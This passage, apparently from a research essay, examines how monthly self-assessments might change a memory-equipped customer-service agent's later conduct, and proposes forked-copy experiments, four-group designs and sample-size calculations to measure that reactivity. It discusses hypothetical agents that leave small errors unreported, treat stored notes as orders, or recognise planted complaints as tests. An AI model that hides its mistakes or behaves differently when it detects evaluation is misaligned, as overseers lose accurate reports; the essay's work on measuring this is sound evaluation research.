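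Even if Lehr and colleagues are right about GPT-4o, they measured its attitudes, not its actions. The model rated Putin but had no opportunity to act on its ratings. It also gave them in the same conversation as the essay, so the whole essay was still in its context, whereas the retailer's agent would have at most one saved sentence in June.

Developers can build dissonance into an agent. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) simulated classic psychology experiments with characters that ran on Google's Gemma 2 model. Before a character based on dissonance theory acted, the software made the model list the character's attitudes and beliefs and look for a conflict. If the model found an important conflict, it recorded the character's discomfort, wrote three ways to resolve the conflict and saved the most plausible to memory, where it could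 guide later behaviour. These characters changed their attitudes as people had in the original experiments. Characters without these steps did not change their attitudes in any of the experiments.

Matyas and colleagues adjusted the simulations by hand until the effects were stable, so the results don't show that dissonance arises in an agent by itself. They suggest that the retailer's agent would need a step that compares its conduct with its past statements. Ordinary memory software may place the April sentence beside the June refund without comparing them.

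A conflict might not lead the agent to report its mistake either. In the *Harvard Gazette* article's example, a smoker who reads that smoking is dangerous may well keep smoking and remind himself of a grandmother who smoked heavily and lived to 90. Similarly, the agent could decide that £9 is too small to count as an error. Dissonance is therefore a possible explanation only for agents with suitable software, and even then it doesn't reliably predict that they will report their mistakes.

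### A saved answer as an instruction

The motivation account describes the note's effect poorly, even though an intention and a stored note can both influence behavior for months. A person's intention should fade once it is carried out, whereas the April sentence would still be in the agent's memory store after the agent had reported its first error, with the same chance of influencing the second. A task-list entry that the software deletes on completion would be closer to an intention, but "always report errors" is never complete.

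A simpler possibility is that the agent treats the note as an instruction. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* gives the best evidence that stored text can steer actions this way. Its 105 scenarios pair a professional task with memories of the user's private life. In one, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue using a tool that can check the data quickly or thoroughly. The stored memory is that the user likes to skim novels, which is no reason to choose the quick check.

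The researchers counted how many of a tool's critical settings changed for the worse:

degradation rate = critical settings that became worse / all critical settings

The rate is the share of a tool's critical settings that the memories made worse, so two out of four would be 0.5. The average rate was between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased memories, depending on the model, and between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories of similar length and detail. Having irrelevant memories in the context therefore explains little of the damage.

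Shared vocabulary explains another part of the excess damage. A memory about "quick" reading might prompt the agent to choose a setting called "quick". When the researchers used memories from a different scenario, with no words in common with the task, the excess damage was 85% of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4. In Llama-3.3-70B, biased memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as explicit instructions to behave as the memories described. The agent thus seems to have treated a description of somebody's habits much like an order.

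This shows that a memory can change an agent's action even when it is irrelevant to that action. It does not show that an assessment would do the same, because the researchers planted the memories. The memories also described the user, whose wishes an agent is supposed to serve, and an agent's own answer to an assessor may affect its actions less. Each scenario had five or six memories, although a small share of biased ones was enough to cause nearly the full effect. The researchers had also repeatedly revised the scenarios to produce as much damage as possible, so the rates are worst cases.

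However, the April sentence is directly relevant to the June refund, so it could have more influence than a remark about novels. Suppose the software retrieves the sentence for one error in four, and the agent reports 90% of those errors instead of 70%. Overall reporting would then rise by a quarter of 20 percentage points, or 5 points. These figures are invented, and the true effect could be zero.

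An effect of this kind would resemble the human one only in that the respondent, after being asked a question, behaves more as the answer described. If the note works as an instruction, a supervisor could place the same words in the store without asking the agent anything, and reporting should rise by about as much. The wording would also matter in a way it shouldn't if the agent had formed an intention. If the memory software shortened the note to "Errors: report", the agent might start to report customers' errors too. And if an engineer deleted the note, the effect should disappear at once.

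People can use notes too. A woman who tells a survey interviewer that she will exercise more might write "exercise" on a card and stick it to the fridge. If she then exercises because she keeps seeing the card, the question has changed her behaviour indirectly. The agent's case would also count as reactivity, because without the question there would have been no note. But the card is not evidence that answering the question changed how the woman thinks about exercise, and the same caution applies to an agent whose behaviour changes only when a note is in its context.

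### When the effect is useful and when it spoils the result

If the retailer wants its agent to report errors, it may welcome the assessment's effect, but a questionnaire is an unreliable way to produce it, because the effect depends on what the agent answers, what it saves and when the software retrieves the saved text. The retailer could instead put the rule in the agent's standing instructions, where the agent would have it in every case, and set limits there, such as leaving out typing mistakes that the agent has already corrected. The saved sentence has no such limits, so an agent that followed "always" literally could send its supervisor too many trivial reports.

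The effect can be harmful when the agent answers candidly. Suppose the agent had told the assessor, "I would probably keep quiet about small errors that nobody had noticed." That answer is more useful than a flattering one because it warns the retailer about a problem. But if the agent saved it and later treated it as an instruction, it might report fewer errors than before. An assessment that drew out honest admissions could then do more harm than one that drew out only promises. This worry is reasonable because a description of a bad habit also led to bad settings in the tool-drift results.

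Whether the effect invalidates the assessment depends on which agent the retailer wants to know about. Suppose it assesses one agent and observes that the agent then reports 85% of its errors. If the retailer keeps using that agent with the same notes, 85% is a fair estimate of its future reporting rate, even though the question helped raise that rate. But if the retailer deploys 200 copies made before the assessment, they have never seen the question and might report only 70% of their errors, leaving twice as many unreported as the retailer expected.

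Comparisons between agents go wrong in a similar way. If one agent has answered questions about honesty every month and another has answered them once, the first may report more errors only because it has more notes on the subject. A retailer that chose the first agent for its honesty would lose that quality if it cleared the agent's memory store before giving it a new job.

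## Experiments that would separate reactivity from real change

The retailer could find out how much of its agent's rise from 3.4 to 4.1 came from the assessments by running the year twice, once with them and once without. Nobody can do this with a person, so survey researchers compare a panel with a fresh sample and then have to allow for dropout. But an engineer can copy the agent on 1 January, before its first assessment. The original takes the assessment every month, the copy takes it only in December, and both handle the same complaints. Since the two start out identical and neither can drop out, only chance and the eleven earlier assessments can make their December scores differ.

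Researchers already fork agents, but usually to avoid reactivity rather than to measure it. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether coding assistants change their manner during long sessions. At up to 12 points in a session, the researchers copied the context, asked the copy questions such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy so that the questions could not affect later answers. In 17 of 23 models, answers given after real work were at least 0.30 points less assistant-like, on a scale from 0 to 3, than answers after meaningless filler of the same length. The size of the shift depended on which model did the scoring. Earlier questions could not have caused it, so an agent's answers can change through work alone.

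*Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) uses a similar method with simulated citizens. They answer the same five questions before and after a message from their municipality, and the software records each answer without adding it to the citizen's history. A researcher could use either method to test for reactivity by adding a second group in which the questions and answers stay in the history.

### Why one pair is not enough

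It is hard to give both copies the same work because a real customer can receive only one reply, so at least one copy needs recorded or simulated customers. A recording stops fitting as soon as a copy does something new. If the fork asks for a photograph of the scratched table and the original didn't, the recording won't include one. A simulated customer can respond to anything, but it adds randomness of its own.

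Small differences then accumulate. Suppose each complaint has a 2% chance of leaving the two copies with noticeably different outcomes, and they handle 30 complaints a month. The chance that their histories still match is 0.98^30, or 55%, after one month, and less than 0.1% after a year. By then, one copy may have notes on a customer it made furious and the other did not. If their scores differ by 0.3, that customer may be the reason.

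Histories don't always diverge in ways that matter. *Propose, Don't Judge* (2026), a study of agents that look for investment factors, replayed part of a recorded run and then let the same model continue live. All five forks matched the original run on every outcome measure. Looking for investment factors may leave less room for accidents than a year of handling complaints. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) reports that how a disturbance spreads can depend on whether the software keeps the full history, cuts it short or summarises it, though its experiments did not include agents that use tools.

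The retailer should therefore run many pairs and average the differences. It should also run some pairs in which neither copy takes the earlier assessments, to see how much two copies differ by chance. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), a method for measuring how stored personal details change a model's reasoning, recommends this kind of control and also the opposite kind, a condition already known to produce a large change. For the second control, the retailer could plant the note "Always rate candour at 5" in one copy. If that didn't raise the December score, the experiment would be unlikely to detect anything subtler.

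### Four groups instead of two

A comparison of two groups shows the total effect of the earlier assessments on a working agent. It doesn't show whether they would have had the same effect without the work. The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design in 1949 that can separate the two. It has four groups, which in this case are every combination of work or no work with earlier assessments or none. All four take the final assessment. Here are some invented December averages:

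| | No complaints to handle | A year of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier assessments | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Monthly assessments | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The work alone raises the score by 3.8 − 3.4 = 0.4, and the assessments alone raise it by 3.5 − 3.4 = 0.1. If the two effects simply added up, agents with both would average 3.9. They average 4.1, and the extra 0.2 is the interaction:

interaction = (4.1 − 3.5) − (3.8 − 3.4) = 0.2

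So the rise of 0.7 consists of 0.4 from the work, 0.1 from the assessments and 0.2 from the combination of the two. The combination might matter because an agent with a note about item 7 records more lessons from complaints about hidden faults. Researchers call this pretest sensitisation, where an earlier test changes how people respond to what follows.

The interaction can also be negative. If assessed agents copied their January ratings every month, both groups in the bottom row would average 3.4, and the interaction would be −0.4. The retailer would see flat ratings and wrongly conclude that a year of complaints had not changed its agent.

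Some studies include only part of this design. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that conversations with language models temporarily moved people's value priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points. In a later phase, the participants completed the same measurements without a model, and their answers did not differ significantly from the baseline. This is reasonable evidence that the measurements alone did not cause the shift, but it can't show whether answering the questionnaire first made the conversations more or less effective.

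### When a first test weakens what follows

The best recent evidence on pretest sensitisation in surveys comes from Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. They repeated six political science experiments in three samples of American adults, totalling 13,163 respondents. For each experiment, they randomly chose whether a respondent answered the outcome question only once or also earlier in the survey. In three experiments, they also randomly assigned each respondent to one of two treatments, which gives all four of Solomon's groups.

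In one of these experiments, some people were told that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. In the sample recruited at random from the population, this raised support for foreign aid by 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1 among people who had not answered the question before, and by 0.065, about a quarter less, among those who had. The effect was smaller when people had already answered the question in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and the average reduction was 20% (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%).

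An influential 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found no significant reduction, but it may have been too small to detect one. Jordan and colleagues point out that single experiments have little power to detect a change of this size. Their own study had about ten times as many observations.

People may hold back from changing their answer because they want to be consistent with their first one. The reduction was 54% among respondents who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, and 2% among the rest. That would fit this explanation, but the treatment itself affected who reported correctly, so Jordan and colleagues call the result suggestive. They had also expected a larger reduction when the two questions were close together, but found a very slight tendency the other way. Both questions were always in the same survey, so this result is weak evidence about questions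 asked months apart.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking the question first in most survey experiments, because a person's first answer accounts for much of the difference between people. Asking first reduced the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, by a median of 49%. A researcher studying people has to accept some distortion to get that precision, but one studying an agent can avoid it by forking the agent in January, assessing the fork and discarding it. She then has a starting score for an agent that has never taken the assessment.

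### Finding the mechanism

If the assessed copies score higher in December, further groups, or arms, can help to show why. Most of these arms don't require running the year again, because the engineer can fork the assessed agents just before the December assessment and edit each fork's notes.

| Arm | Result | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the assessment records | Ratings fall to the level of the unassessed copies | The agent uses the records while it answers |
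| Keep the old questions but remove the answers | Ratings stay high | Familiarity with the test, or recognition of it |
| Keep the old questions but remove the answers | Ratings fall | Copying old answers, or consistency with them |
| Substitute another agent's answers | Ratings move towards the other agent's | Copying, or treating the note as an instruction |
| Give an unrelated questionnaire of equal length all year | Ratings rise as much as with the real one | A general effect of being tested, or of extra text in memory |
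| Observe ordinary work | Disclosures of faults rise along with the ratings | Real change |
| Observe ordinary work | Only the ratings rise | Reporting change |

For the substitution, the other agent should have given clearly different answers, such as a 2 on item 7 every month. If the retailer's agent then moves towards 2, it can repeat a view without having held it. It might also move away from 2, as many models moved away from their first answers in Armstrong's experiment. In a separate test, the engineer can change only the label, presenting the same ratings as "your answers" in one fork and "another agent's answers" in another. This is possible because an agent with fixed weights has no recollection of January to compare with the note. If only the first label has an effect, the effect comes from something like consistency with one's own record.

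*Propose, Don't Judge* included shuffled memory among its six memory conditions, and the retailer could similarly attach each old rating to the wrong item. The average rating in the notes would stay the same, but an agent that copied item by item would copy the wrong numbers.

The unrelated questionnaire has to run all year. It could ask for 20 ratings of sofa fabrics, in the same format and on the same dates. Without this arm, the retailer might credit the content of item 7 with an effect that any questionnaire would have had. The risk is real, because the length and happiness questions in *Don't Ask* displaced the models' internal states equally far. But shifts of equal size can still differ in other ways. In that study, the model's happiness rating was more closely related to its state after the happiness question than to its state after the length question. The retailer should therefore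 compare the two arms item by item as well as on average.

Some explanations predict a pattern across several arms. If the agent has learned to give approved answers, its ratings should rise on the virtues the retailer likes while its conduct stays the same. The rise should disappear when the engineer deletes the records the agent learned from, including any comments from the manager. Practice should make the ratings vary less between forks, but it may not raise them. A crystallised attitude should persist when the questions are reworded and show in the agent's conduct.

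Evidence about conduct should come from the logs, because a new set of questions would be another assessment. Someone who doesn't know which copies were assessed can count how often each one told a customer about a fault the customer had missed. The fairest comparison is between the assessed and unassessed copies' replies to the same complaints. If the engineer plants complaints to produce more cases, the agent may recognise them as tests.

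### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting the assessment records in December prevents only the effects they would have had from then on. Suppose the February note on item 7 led the agent to mention a weak table leg in March, and the customer thanked it. The agent then saved a second note, "Customers appreciate hearing about weak parts", and mentioned more faults in April. The second note is a record of work, so a search for assessment records won't find it. If the provider trained a new version on the spring's conversations, the habit may also be in the weights, and deleting files won't remove it.

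Comparison with the unassessed copies shows how much of the effect remains after the records are deleted. If the assessed agents average 4.1, the same agents with their records deleted average 3.95, and the unassessed copies average 3.8, then half of the 0.3 gap depended on having the records in December. The other half was already stored in the agents' other notes or their weights. In another arm, the engineer could delete the records straight after each monthly assessment, before they can influence any work. If those agents average 3.8 in December, the records probably caused the whole gap.

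Deleting every note would also remove what the agent had learned from its customers, which is the real change the retailer wants to measure. It also isn't always clear where else traces of the assessments might be stored. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found that the work it reviewed focuses more often on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on discarding or repairing it. A copy of the agent made before the first assessment is a better comparison than an agent whose memory someone has tried to clean.

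### How many agents it would take

The number of agents depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread of scores. With two equal and independent groups, a two-sided 5% test and 80% power (a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect if it is real), the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Two of the averages from the human question-behaviour studies, 0.24 and 0.06, give an idea of the range. An effect of 0.24 needs about 270 agents per group and an effect of 0.06 about 4,400. At 30 complaints a month, the second experiment would take more than three million simulated complaints.

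The retailer's problem may be easier. If unassessed copies differ by a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a gap of 0.3 points is an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and 44 agents per group would be enough to detect it. Separating the gap into its parts takes more agents. An interaction needs twice as many agents per group as a simple difference of the same size, and the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. An interaction one-fifth as large as the effect of the work therefore needs 50 times as many agents per group as that effect does.

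It is tempting to save money by assessing one agent hundreds of times in December, using a new fork each time. This gives a precise score for that agent, but says nothing about how its year might otherwise have gone. Suppose agents' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, and repeated answers from the same agent vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. A hundred assessments of one agent estimate the group's average with a standard error of

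√(0.4² + 0.3² / 100) = 0.40

whereas one assessment of each of a hundred agents gives √((0.4² + 0.3²) / 100) = 0.05, which is eight times as precise. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) put the same question 15 times to each of 30 simulated respondents and found their answers highly consistent. Those 450 answers therefore contain little more information about differences between respondents than the first 30.

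Pairing can reduce the number legitimately. If the two forks in a pair share a starting state and a stream of complaints, subtracting one score from the other removes whatever those had in common. With a correlation of r between the two scores in a pair, the number of pairs needed is about 15.7 × (1 − r) / d²:

| Effect | Independent agents per group | Pairs if r = 0.5 | Pairs if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
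| 0.24 | 270 | 140 | 30 |
| 0.06 | 4,400 | 2,200 | 440 |

The correlation will probably fall over the year as the histories diverge, so the last column may be optimistic. Pairing also helps only if the pairs differ from one another, for instance because each has its own customers. If every fork starts from the same January agent and handles the same complaints, r is about zero. The scores may then vary less, which also reduces the number of agents needed, but the result applies only to that agent and those customers. A claim about AI agents in general would also require testing different models and memory systems.

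### A study of value drift

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, ran one of the larger experiments on whether agents' values change over time. They created about 1,200 characters from respondents to the World Values Survey. Each character had about six conversations on topics such as water limits for farmers, and kept a memory of the earlier ones. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 6.4% of characters showed value drift by the stricter of two criteria.

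The experiment could not have detected reactivity, because it measured every character throughout. At each turn, the prompt included an instruction to consider whether the discussion justified re-examining the character's values, and to choose between incorporating, exploring and dismissing the other side's values. After each conversation, a model rated how far the character's values had shifted and how likely they were to shift in future. The software included those ratings in the prompts for later conversations.

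These ratings could have either increased or reduced drift. Repeated questions about changing its values might push a character to change them, while a stored rating of "unlikely to change" might keep them stable. The prompts also restated the character's assigned values at every turn and reminded the model that values change slowly, so the procedure may explain some of the low drift. The drift measure also compares the first two conversations with the whole history, which includes those two, and this overlap makes change harder to detect.

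The final scoring was less likely to affect the characters, because a separate model read the transcripts afterwards and nothing it wrote went back to them. Atif and colleagues also ran a version without the characters' demographic details, but it kept the questions about changing values. To test for reactivity, they would need a group with no such questions and no stored ratings, and perhaps another with an equally long task about something else. The study set out to test whether simulated people hold on to the values they are given, so leaving out these groups isn't a fault.

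*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) compared groups of agents with and without a deliberate push towards some value. Removing the measurement from this design would also have removed the interaction, because the agents' answers to the value questions were also the messages they passed to one another.

No one appears to have published a comparison of assessed and unassessed copies of an agent with a memory store. Ding and colleagues come closest in method, since they built tools to fork a session and question the copy, but they discarded each copy after questioning it and so did not find out what it would have done next.
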